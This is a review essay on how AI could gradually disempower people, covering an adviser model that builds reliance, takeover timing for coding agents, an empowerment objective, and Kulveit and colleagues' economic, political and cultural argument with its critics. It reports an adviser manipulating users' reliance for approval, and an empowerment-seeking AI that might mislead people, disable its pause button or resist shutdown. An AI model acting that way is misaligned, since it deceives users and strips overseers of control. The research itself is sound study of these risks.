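Dell'Acqua's reviewer relies on the machine because it is good, whereas *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) examines an AI that makes people rely on it regardless of its quality. This AI can only give advice, a design that some AI safety researchers have regarded as safe because people can ignore the advice.

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

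$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades on its own, and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message $m_t$ encourages it. In Oberman's example, a person asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can no longer work out the route alone.

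His index of disempowerment is

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t=V^{\text{alone}}(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\left[V_t^{\text{beh}}\right]$$

The first term is the value she could have attained from her starting situation $x_0$ without an adviser, judged by what she wanted at the beginning. The second is the value she can expect from round $t$ onwards, given her current situation and how much she now relies on the advice. The index equals a displacement term plus a channel term, minus a credit for benevolence. Displacement is how much worse off her changed situation would leave her even if she stopped listening today. The channel term is the further value she can no longer guarantee herself, because part of her behaviour follows the advice whatever it is. The credit reflects how much better the adviser treats her than it could at worst.

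In Oberman's simplest example, a person's index is zero if her adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, however much she relies on the advice. But if she follows it 60 per cent of the time, she can guarantee herself only 40 per cent of the value she could get alone. The channel term is therefore a better guide to her effective influence than the whole index.

Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the person's approval, and that people who rely on it more also approve of it more. The adviser can therefore gain by giving up some approval now to build reliance. In his numerical example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now and closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance. Each later round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. With this discount, the first such message adds about 0.097 units of later approval in a session of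 15 rounds, so the best strategy never includes one, but it adds about 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds, where the best strategy does include it. By the same formulas, an adviser with no limit on the number of rounds would build reliance for 64 rounds and stop when the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

Low reliance on the adviser at launch therefore does not guarantee low reliance later. A fixed cap on reliance limits the channel term, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither reverses displacement that has already happened. A cap may also be hard to maintain because, as Oberman points out, the people running any institution that enforced it would be users themselves.

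The results depend on the link between reliance and approval, because without it the adviser has no reason to build reliance. The quality of the advice does not affect how reliance grows, so the model is about persuasion and would apply equally to a bad adviser. It leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. But it also omits deskilling, which Oberman says would add a loss that neither safeguard limits.

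### When to take control back

Someone who has delegated a task still has to decide when to step in. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study this decision for AI agents that carry out long tasks such as coding. Errors in such work tend to cluster: an agent that misreads a failed test, for example, edits the wrong file and gets a misleading result, which throws off its next diagnosis. In an exploratory analysis of records from real coding sessions, Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier incidents improved predictions of later ones.

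In Yan and colleagues' model, each incident raises the rate of further incidents for a while, and the effect then fades. A supervisor chooses how much to check and how urgently to switch control between the person and the AI. The supervisor aims to maximise the project's quality and progress, minus operating costs and penalties for each handover and for instability. Yan and colleagues trained a program to find a good policy in simulation. In the run they illustrate, the policy becomes more likely to take over after incidents and to hand control back after a quiet spell. It scored better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout.

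How much control the person has depends mainly on how strongly one incident triggers another. When the AI starts in charge, the person controls the project for 46.4 per cent of the time in the baseline case. Her share rises to 73.6 per cent if the triggering is 50 per cent stronger and falls to 0.9 per cent if it is 50 per cent weaker. The fixed cost of human operation matters nearly as much. Raising it from 75 to 125 per cent of its baseline level cuts her share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. A higher handover fee favours whoever is already in charge, so the person gets less time if the AI starts and more if she does.

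These results assume that checking weakens the chain of errors and that the supervisor sees each incident immediately. Yan and colleagues say that delays in detection could let incidents accumulate and make continuous supervision more valuable. The model also keeps the person's skill constant, however long the AI has been in charge. This matters most when the AI is reliable, because the person then gets so little practice. A share of 0.9 per cent is nine hours in a thousand, which would leave Bainbridge's operators poorly prepared to take over. The model therefore probably understates the risk of handing over nearly everything and stepping in only when something goes wrong.

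### An AI that aims to preserve human power

Designers could also make human power part of what an AI tries to achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such an objective. They start by measuring the power of a person $h$ in a situation $s$:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that she would attain goal $g$ from that situation, discounted for delay, and the sum covers every goal she might have. The AI therefore does not need to know which goals she has. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can attain reliably, and the paper suggests 2. At that value, someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals she chooses has three bits of power. If she had a 50 per cent chance of attaining whichever she chose, she would have one bit.

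They then combine everyone's power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ gives extra weight in the aggregate to the people who have least. When $\xi$ is 3, no gain to seven other people with one bit each can make up for taking away one person's only bit. The AI tends to choose actions that raise the aggregate over the long run, and it disfavors sharp falls and uncertainty.

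Heitzig and Potham show that, in some simple cases, such an AI would ask for confirmation before an irreversible action and avoid offering people more options than they can handle. They also list less welcome effects. The AI might mislead people about how others will behave if the truth would make them cooperate less. It might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, and might sometimes refuse to be paused. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, because the AI would cause them only when doing so increased human power as the AI measures it.

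That measure counts the power people get from the AI as their own, which causes the resistance to shutdown. In the paper's example, the AI usually leaves its pause button working, but disables it if the gap between a person's power with and without its help is too large. The more people depend on the AI, the stronger its reason to stop them from switching it off. Asimov's Machines protected themselves for much the same reason. This also assumes that the AI can accurately predict how people behave and what they could achieve, and Heitzig and Potham warn that it might settle on a convenient but false picture of both.

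The basic objective does not reliably discourage dependence. Heitzig and Potham suggest also making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of turning into a system that acts at random or even tries to reduce human power. This would give the AI a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

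## The argument that institutions stop serving people they no longer need

Designers could give an AI the objective of keeping people powerful, but nobody designed economies, governments or cultures for that purpose. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people tolerably well mainly because they depend on people, and that they will serve them less well once AI can do the same work better and more cheaply. Their paper appeared in January 2025, and a version for ICML, a large machine-learning conference, followed that year under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

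The argument begins with two ways people influence large systems. Explicit influence consists of deliberate acts such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit influence comes from institutions' dependence on human labour and thought. A government that wants engineers has to build schools, and a general who wants to break up a protest needs soldiers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it.

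If AI replaces human labour and thought, implicit influence disappears. Explicit influence also weakens, because a strike by workers who aren't needed puts no pressure on the employer. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can spread to the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. They also expect the loss to be permanent, a claim that needs a separate argument.

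This argument is about the future, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. By the paper's own figures, labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so the main trend it warns of had not begun when it was written. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, some economic models and a comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue.

### The economy

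Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP. (Labour's 60 per cent measures the same economy by income instead of spending, so the two figures cannot be added together.) People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. A café's customers get coffee because they have wages to spend, whether or not anyone in the supply chain cares about them.

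AI could break this loop by replacing the wage earners. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for nearly all cognitive work, including whatever the displaced workers would have moved on to. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and minimum wage laws don't apply to it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision about investments and suppliers would be slower than its rivals. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon do the accounts won't train as an accountant, so companies will have fewer accountants to hire and another reason to buy the AI.

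Competition can displace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which firms can employ people, machines or both. Under some conditions, firms mix the two, and human employment changes smoothly as AI improves. Under others, each firm is all-human or all-machine, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the all-human firms at once.

However, pay doesn't have to fall when labour's share of income does. Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimated that labour's share in twelve industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it would raise pay. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and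 the paper warns of political dangers if workers own little capital.

Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent while the economy grew sixfold. Workers would earn as much in total as before and could buy as much coffee, if its price held. But their wages would have one-sixth as much influence on what the economy produced, and other buyers could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities.

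In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit complained that economists' models of this future change a few parameters and assume that society's structure stays the same. The complaint is reasonable, but it also means he can't rely on a result like Restrepo's.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but doubts that they will all lose economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among AI workers, which can be copied, may push wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax whatever is left. Davidson expects great inequality, because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

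Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response*, a comment on Davidson's post, that ownership protects people less than it seems to. Investors would have to hold the right assets while the whole economy changed. The 2025 paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, though Davidson answered that this is already true. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it means capital can replace wages as a source of influence only for people the state continues to protect.

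### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and wider political rights, because governments wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. They expect governments to replace people with AI for reasons that each make sense on their own. A country that kept human analysts and commanders might fall behind its rivals. AI administrators would work all night and, if the government could control them, would not take bribes or refuse orders.

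An imaginary country shows how the incentives could change. It taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. AI then doubles its GDP and cuts labour's share of GDP from 60 to 10 per cent, while the tax rates stay the same. The amounts are in billions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 60 | 270 |
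| Total revenue | 240 | 330 |

The government has 90 billion more to spend, but less financial reason to treat its citizens well, because wages now supply 18 per cent of its revenue, down from 75. A school programme that costs 5 billion a year and raises wages by 4 per cent would once have brought in 7.2 billion in extra tax and paid for itself. Now it would bring in 2.4 billion and lose money. A month-long general strike that stopped all production would once have cost the treasury 20 billion. If the machines can run without people, a month-long strike would now cost it 5 billion.

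Raising taxes on wages would not restore the old relationship. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour:

$$\max\frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}}=\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the ceiling in the imaginary country falls from 46 per cent of GDP to 9.5 per cent, or 190 billion, which is less than the government spent before AI arrived.

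The example also assumes that the AI companies pay tax at home. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes countries like the United States, whose residents own the AI, from countries like the United Kingdom, where much of the profit would go abroad as licence fees. A country like the United Kingdom could lose its wage taxes and get little in return. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use at the point of sale, partly so that such countries can collect some tax. This would help pay for public services, but the government would still depend on machines for its revenue.

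Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with the paper's conclusion, doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He refers to Mitt Romney's 2012 remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no income tax. They could still vote. Pensioners are an even better example, because they do little paid work and governments are afraid to offend them. However, pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and who staff the tax office and the army.

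Mowshowitz thinks people's leverage comes from their ability to refuse work and to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case on this point than on taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that contains their relatives, and even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check by replacing soldiers and police and by predicting unrest before it grows. Elections might continue, but a defeated government would need far fewer people's cooperation to ignore the result if it could rely on automated forces.

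AI could also replace the officials and lawyers who interpret the law. Politicians might ask it which laws to pass, how to draft legislation and what existing law means. Citizens could then face rules they cannot follow without an AI system to explain them. Davidson sees nothing wrong with this if the AI serves people well, and compares letting humans decide to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. His comparison suits questions of competence better than questions about what people want, which elections are supposed to settle.

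### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from rents on a resource such as oil, rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Oil supplies about 75 per cent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that a state which needs its citizens less can become more independent of them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the comparison in detail.

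The record is mixed. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat for decades afterwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the oil wealth. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face, since a ruler who fears a revolt has reason to buy support with public services.

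Norway did better still, and its citizens kept political control as well as sharing the money. Its sovereign wealth fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. But the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, before anyone found oil there. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

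These cases support a weaker claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work can neglect them, but whether it does depends on its institutions and the threats it faces. Oman's people also became much healthier without gaining the power to choose their ruler, which shows that welfare can improve without a matching gain in influence.

AI could make the incentives worse than oil does. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop other industries, and it still needs people as clerks and soldiers. AI could do those jobs, as well as the surveillance that warns a ruler of a revolt. Drago and Laine therefore expect autocracies to neglect their people if AI replaces human labour, and they think democracy is probably necessary to prevent this. But established democracies would start closer to Norway's position than to Equatorial Guinea's.

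The comparison with oil states is also limited because humans still hold power in them. In Equatorial Guinea, oil money gave great power to the president and his circle. Oil states can show how ordinary citizens lose influence, but they offer no example of all humans losing it.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as things that spread from person to person and compete for attention. Some, such as a good recipe, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now even the harmful ones have needed living people to carry them, and a community whose beliefs were ruinous enough tended to lose out to others, which set a rough limit on how destructive a culture could become.

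AI can write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, so that limit could disappear. People have good reasons to use AI in these ways. An AI companion has endless patience, and AI can cheaply produce stories and songs to suit one person's taste. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it may be left out.

The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading, so it is weak evidence that culture can stop depending on people to spread it. It does show that a pattern can persist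 partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Davidson agrees that the old limit would no longer apply, but he expects people with money to go on deciding what sells. He thinks those who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what buyers want. His example is the anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power. These accounts influence right-wing political discussion in America, including the opinions of some extremely rich readers. Davidson grants that the point is interesting, but notes that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Human ownership is only limited reassurance, because people already produce clickbait for money.

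Another participant in the discussion offered a better reason for hope. The French court read Voltaire, though he criticized aristocratic privilege, because few writers on its own side were as witty. With AI, any side could easily produce witty writing. Even if defenders of human influence paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose the message they preferred. This assumes that extra resources soon stop making content more persuasive, which nobody has established for AI much more capable than today's.

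### How a loss in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two common answers to the economic and political dangers, having the state redistribute money and having democratic culture restrain the state, move the burden to other systems under the same pressure. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages. But citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments, which gives it leverage over them. Stronger state control of AI-made culture could likewise protect people from manipulation while giving officials more power over what people hear.

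People can use the connections between these systems for harm as well as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. An AI company could use its profits to resist limits on automation, and weaker limits would increase its profits.

Davidson asked why the three systems would not reinforce one another in the good direction, given that they start out serving people fairly well. The paper's partial answer is that all three face the same pressure at once to replace people with something cheaper and better. But neither side has estimated how strong that pressure is compared with the forces that resist it, so it is unclear which way the feedback would run.

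### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" but was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected ownership of AI to be widely spread, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply. He also pointed out that an individual would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against him, but that this hardly ever happens because other people don't collude. He saw no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude either, and predicted "checks and balances forever".

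Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't involve collusion. Each company or government hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and people lose influence without anyone conspiring against them. Competition between AI systems might make things worse, since people would have to coordinate to stop the loss of influence. This reply answers the objection about collusion. Cowen's lone individual is safe partly because many people have separate uses for him, as a worker, a customer or a neighbour, and the paper is about what happens when those uses disappear.

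His question about control is harder to dismiss. It resembles Susan Calvin's reply in Asimov's story that mankind never had any say in its future. Mowshowitz answers that no single body was in charge, but that human preferences, unequally weighted, did most to shape events. He adds that systems that failed people badly enough collapsed or were replaced. On this view, people have had effective influence without anyone having control, and losing it would be a real change.

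Mowshowitz also disputes that widespread ownership would help. He expects owners to let their AI systems act independently, because those who insist on approving each step will lose to those who don't. Davidson answers that an owner can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep the money. They disagree, in effect, about whether formal authority over an AI's earnings would still give owners real influence.

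### Power for a few people or for nobody

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or power ending up with a small group of people. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to stop it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

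Kulveit answered that leaders of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Centuries ago the king had a large say in which customs duties his officials collected, and he could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has little say over the duties or how the money is spent. Kulveit expects governments to align their AI with the institution, and leaders to end up approving whatever the AI recommends. If the AI instead obeyed a president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

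A reader reasonably objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. The tax authority example shows that formal authority can outlast effective influence by centuries, but British history suggests that rulers fight before they give up that influence.

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might give up control willingly. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains would fall behind. Leaders might also agree that they should stop competing but fail to agree on how to divide the gains. These outcomes are possible, but the co-author didn't show that they would be common enough to leave no powerful person in charge.

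The outcome of this dispute would change little for most people, because a citizen whose work and vote no longer matter has lost her influence whether a handful of executives or nobody has gained it. It matters more for humanity as a whole, because a small group of people could still change course and might choose to share their power.

### AI that represents its users

Many researchers hope alignment would solve the problem. If everyone had a capable AI that faithfully pursued their interests, it could invest their money, explain new laws and warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit thinks the danger remains if alignment means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes acceptably. He agrees it would go away if AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Faithful personal AI falls somewhere between these two kinds of alignment,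 and people would have to get it from companies with interests of their own.

Davidson tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their products to what customers want. Truthful AI is available, but most people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies supply it. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, while those who worry about it start fewer companies and own a shrinking share of the economy.

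Law is another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers that the gains from automation will go to someone, and that protection against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. Votes and laws did work for credit scoring, where Congress changed the rules that lenders' machines had to follow. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend legal measures, including human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But they regard these mostly as stopgaps, because each one sacrifices some economic value, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests giving every citizen a share of computing power, which people could withhold much as workers now withhold labour. This would replace some of the lost leverage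 as long as the government honoured the arrangement.

Davidson also argues that people can wait, because a gradual process would give them time to understand the problem and respond with the help of better AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war or a shortage of chips could prevent. But the model in which human-only firms disappear all at once suggests that the process may not be slow, and people would also need to know what to look for. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the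 share that oil states get from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the process was under way.

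## Whether lost influence could be permanent, and whether it would be a loss

A rising share of corporate taxes in government revenue might be a sign that people were losing influence, but it would not show whether they would get it back. Countries have recovered from dictatorships, and Klarna went back to hiring people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect no recovery from gradual disempowerment. Other writers doubt that people should want their influence back if machines make better decisions.

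### What permanence would require

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if it is locked in, so that people have no realistic way to regain influence. They picture influence on a scale from 0 to 1, without claiming that anyone can yet measure it. A score near 0 in 2060 would not show that the loss was permanent, because it would cover only that year. Another century without recovery would not show it either. Showing permanence would require an explanation of why people would remain unable to regain influence.

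They also show how easily a risk estimate can leave this outcome out. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let $E$ be any permanent disaster, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. If $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then

$$P(E)=P(C)\,(1-Q)+P(E\text{ without }C)$$

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding a permanent disaster afterwards is 80 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent disaster is then 2 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance that people slide into permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, the total risk is 5 per cent, and a forecaster who studies only catastrophes will miss more than half of it.

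### Whether AI could make lock-in possible

Every human institution so far has either changed or ended. Leaders die, their successors want other things, and later readers disagree about what the founding documents meant. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do would remove these causes of change. A digital file can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and corrects errors by comparing them. An institution could store its goals this way, together with an AI system that can work out how they apply to new cases. It could staff itself with copies of that system, check them against the original and replace any that had drifted.

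Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes further ways that lost influence could become permanent. Rulers who existed as software would not die of old age. People who designed the next generation of minds could choose its values. And if star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them.

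History gives several reasons to doubt that a loss of influence would be permanent. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. The Catholic Church has lasted far longer, but it has changed. It once condemned lending at interest, and the Vatican now has a bank. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for only four years before another country built them. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that aviation, medicine and finance developed rules for managing their hazards, though they take this only as evidence that institutions can adapt, not that they will adapt in time.

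The argument for lock-in includes a reply to each of these cases, but the replies depend on conditions that may never hold. Error correction preserves a file perfectly, but it cannot show that the AI interpreting the file understood the founders correctly. Copies of one system may also share a fault that none of them can detect in the others. And someone would have to defeat or win over every serious rival before the institution could take lasting control.

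These doubts are weaker when nobody is in charge. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution with fixed goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe many companies and governments that compete and keep changing. AI-run institutions could decay, drift and replace one another for ever without people regaining any influence, just as competition between car makers did not bring back work for horses. Rivalry helps people only if some of the rivals need them, as kings once needed taxpayers. The instability of institutions is therefore a good reason to doubt that one set of goals will rule for ever, but it gives little reason to expect that people will regain influence.

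### What would keep delegation reversible

It is easier to examine whether people could take decisions back from software by looking at a single organisation. Suppose a bank has relied for ten years on lending software that has worked well, and its directors now want a new lending policy. They would need four things.

Someone must still know how to judge a loan. The bank could have kept thirty of its three hundred officers in practice by giving them a random sample of files to decide unaided. This would have cost money every year and looked like waste in most years.

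The bank also needs a working alternative, because it cannot stop lending for two years while it trains people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a fallback must be independent of the failure it is meant to cover. A second supplier may not be independent if its software runs on the same underlying model. They recommend testing the changeover in advance, as hospitals do when they rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail.

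The third requirement is the legal power to withdraw. The directors have it if their contract lets them leave and no regulator requires them to use the software. But switching off one component may not stop the process it belongs to. If the bank has been selling its scores to insurers and landlords, they can keep using those scores after the bank switches the software off.

Finally, the directors need enough time to act between noticing a problem and suffering harm they cannot undo. Knight Capital had skilled staff and the right to switch off its trading software, but its staff took 45 minutes to work out what to stop.

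A shortage of any of the four can trap the bank, and only the legal power is easy to verify from documents. A government would need the same four things on a much larger scale. It could easily keep the legal power, which costs almost nothing, while saving money on the other three.

### The case for letting machines decide

Even if people could take decisions back from machines, they might be wrong to do so. Suppose human dispatchers at an ambulance service make 60 fatal mistakes a year and a machine would make 40. If the service keeps the dispatchers so that people stay in control, twenty more patients die each year. Patients never agreed to this added risk, and they would probably find protecting human influence a strange reason for it.

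*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) applies this reasoning to government. A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and in Sætra's version the experts are machines. His argument has three premises. The first is that people should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and that the first task of politics is to find out what those are. The second is that governments should adopt the policies that serve those values best. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in some areas of science, engineering and economics. Sætra assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, and says that until it is true his paper can be considered "null and void".

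He then imagines a society that finds a magical decision box. Nobody can work out how it reasons, but in rigorous tests it clearly beats human experts at making policies that achieve the goals it is given, and nobody has found a major error. Sætra asks whether the society should use it and considers five objections.

One objection is that people need political activity to live well. He replies that few people take much part in politics now. Another objection is that government without participation is illegitimate. He answers that citizens would still debate society's goals, and might find these debates easier to join than arguments about tax schedules. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a service that transports donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

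A third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra thinks this is too broad, because it would rule out even brake assistance in cars. On transparency, he points out that politicians don't fully understand their economists either, and that people could judge the machine by its results. He also suggests that the machine's makers or a human council could be held accountable for what it does.

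Sætra's defence requires society to have control and backup mechanisms in case the machine fails or people want to use it less, and it requires people to keep choosing society's values and direction. He calls the defence shallow partly because it leaves out bias, privacy and liberty.

Sætra's replies about participation and transparency compare the machine with present governments, which is fair up to a point. But a minister who distrusts her economists can hire others and hear the two groups argue. With the machine, she can only look at the results, which for a pension reform may take thirty years to appear. According to a University of Oslo summary, Sætra also concludes that if human involvement in politics matters, people may need new and stronger arguments for it.

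### Who decides what counts as better

One of Sætra's examples is a system that sets speed limits and traffic lights to keep traffic moving while minimising casualties. Suppose it finds two good policies for a country, and each year the faster one saves travellers 3 million more hours but causes 40 more deaths. Choosing the faster policy means valuing a life at less than 75,000 hours of travelling time. The system could use the risks drivers already take to estimate what trade-off they would accept, but someone would still have to decide whether drivers' behaviour is the right guide when pedestrians bear some of the risk.

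Sætra would leave this choice to people, since it concerns values, but government involves thousands of such choices. If citizens decide only that they want safety and mobility, the machine or its makers will decide how to weigh lives against mobility. Citizens could make every such trade-off themselves, but then they would be doing much of the work the machine was supposed to take over. People also often discover what they value by looking at particular cases, so a society that debated only its fundamental values might not know them very well.

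Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. Sætra's conditions would not fully prevent this. Danaher defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. It need not involve a machine seizing power, and he thinks it can do a great deal of good.

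Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The warehouse wastes less and works faster. The workers know what the system is for, but they cannot find anything without it. He thinks knowing a system's purpose is not enough when the state uses force. People whom software picks for tax investigations, for example, must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely evaders.

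He does not conclude that governments should give up such software. In his view legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so good results could justify a loss of understanding. He considers ways to prevent that loss and finds problems with all of them. Human reviewers would become a new elite of experts whom everyone else had to trust. Drugs or implants that modestly improved people's thinking would not let them follow calculations on billions of records. Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but this would give them more data without helping them understand it.

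Danaher also considered giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, which he thought would soon be possible and is now ordinary. He objected that people who rely on a calculator do not understand the calculation. This seems too pessimistic about language models, which can explain a decision in plain words and answer follow-up questions. But the citizen would still have to trust that the explanation matched what the government's system had done. Danaher's later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, is more balanced and finds that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people.

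Sætra and Danaher disagree most clearly about opacity. Danaher does not accept that the opacity of existing systems justifies governments in using more opaque ones. Sætra answers that a new system only has to be better than the present one. If the change is reversible, Sætra has the stronger case, because people can try the automated system and go back if they dislike it. If the change is irreversible, comparing the automated system with today's government is not enough, because people would also give up any better arrangements they might have invented later.

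### Steering people for their own good

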